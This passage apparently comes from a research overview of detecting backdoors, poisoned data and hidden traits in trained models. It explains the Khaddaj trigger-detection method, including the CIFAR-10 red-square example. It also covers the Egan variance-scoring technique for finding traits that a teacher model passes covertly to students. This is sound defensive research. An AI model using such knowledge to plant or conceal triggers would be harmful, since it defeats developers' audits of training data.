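Comparison with substitute data matters, as Wang and colleagues' results for New York show. A developer who compared the model only before and after training on the biased data would blame that data for a fall from 75.8% to 3.4%, but ordinary data caused an even larger fall. The rest of the training set matters too. Clarke and colleagues found that the same examples can have little effect in one set and cause harm in another.

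Such comparisons are practical for the small datasets that developers use late in training. Wang and colleagues' run on the panda data took 42 minutes on one graphics processor. Repeating a large model's initial training to test each suspicious source would take far too much computing.

Khaddaj and colleagues turned the comparison into a way of finding triggers. Let *g*(*k*) be how strongly models favour the labelled answer on examples with a certain feature, averaged over models whose training data contained exactly *k* other examples with it. The feature's strength is

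*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

or how much one more example changes the result. Their detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data and flags the examples that contain it. If some other feature is stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger anyway. To illustrate the idea, they put a red square in 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures and trained 100,000 small models on random halves of the set. The practical version approximates this at lower cost.

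These comparisons still require a developer to choose which behaviour to measure. Egan and colleagues try to avoid that by having one teacher write several datasets on different tasks and training a copy of the student on each. A hidden trait should change the parameters similarly each time, while the changes from learning skills should vary with the task. Their method divides the average change in each direction by its variance across the copies. For example, a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 would score 100, while a skill with an average change of 5 and a variance of 4 would score 1.25, so the trait would stand out despite its smaller average change.

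The researchers then amplified the direction with the highest score, and the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in reply to unrelated questions. The calculation returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to read the model's answers and decide whether they reveal one.
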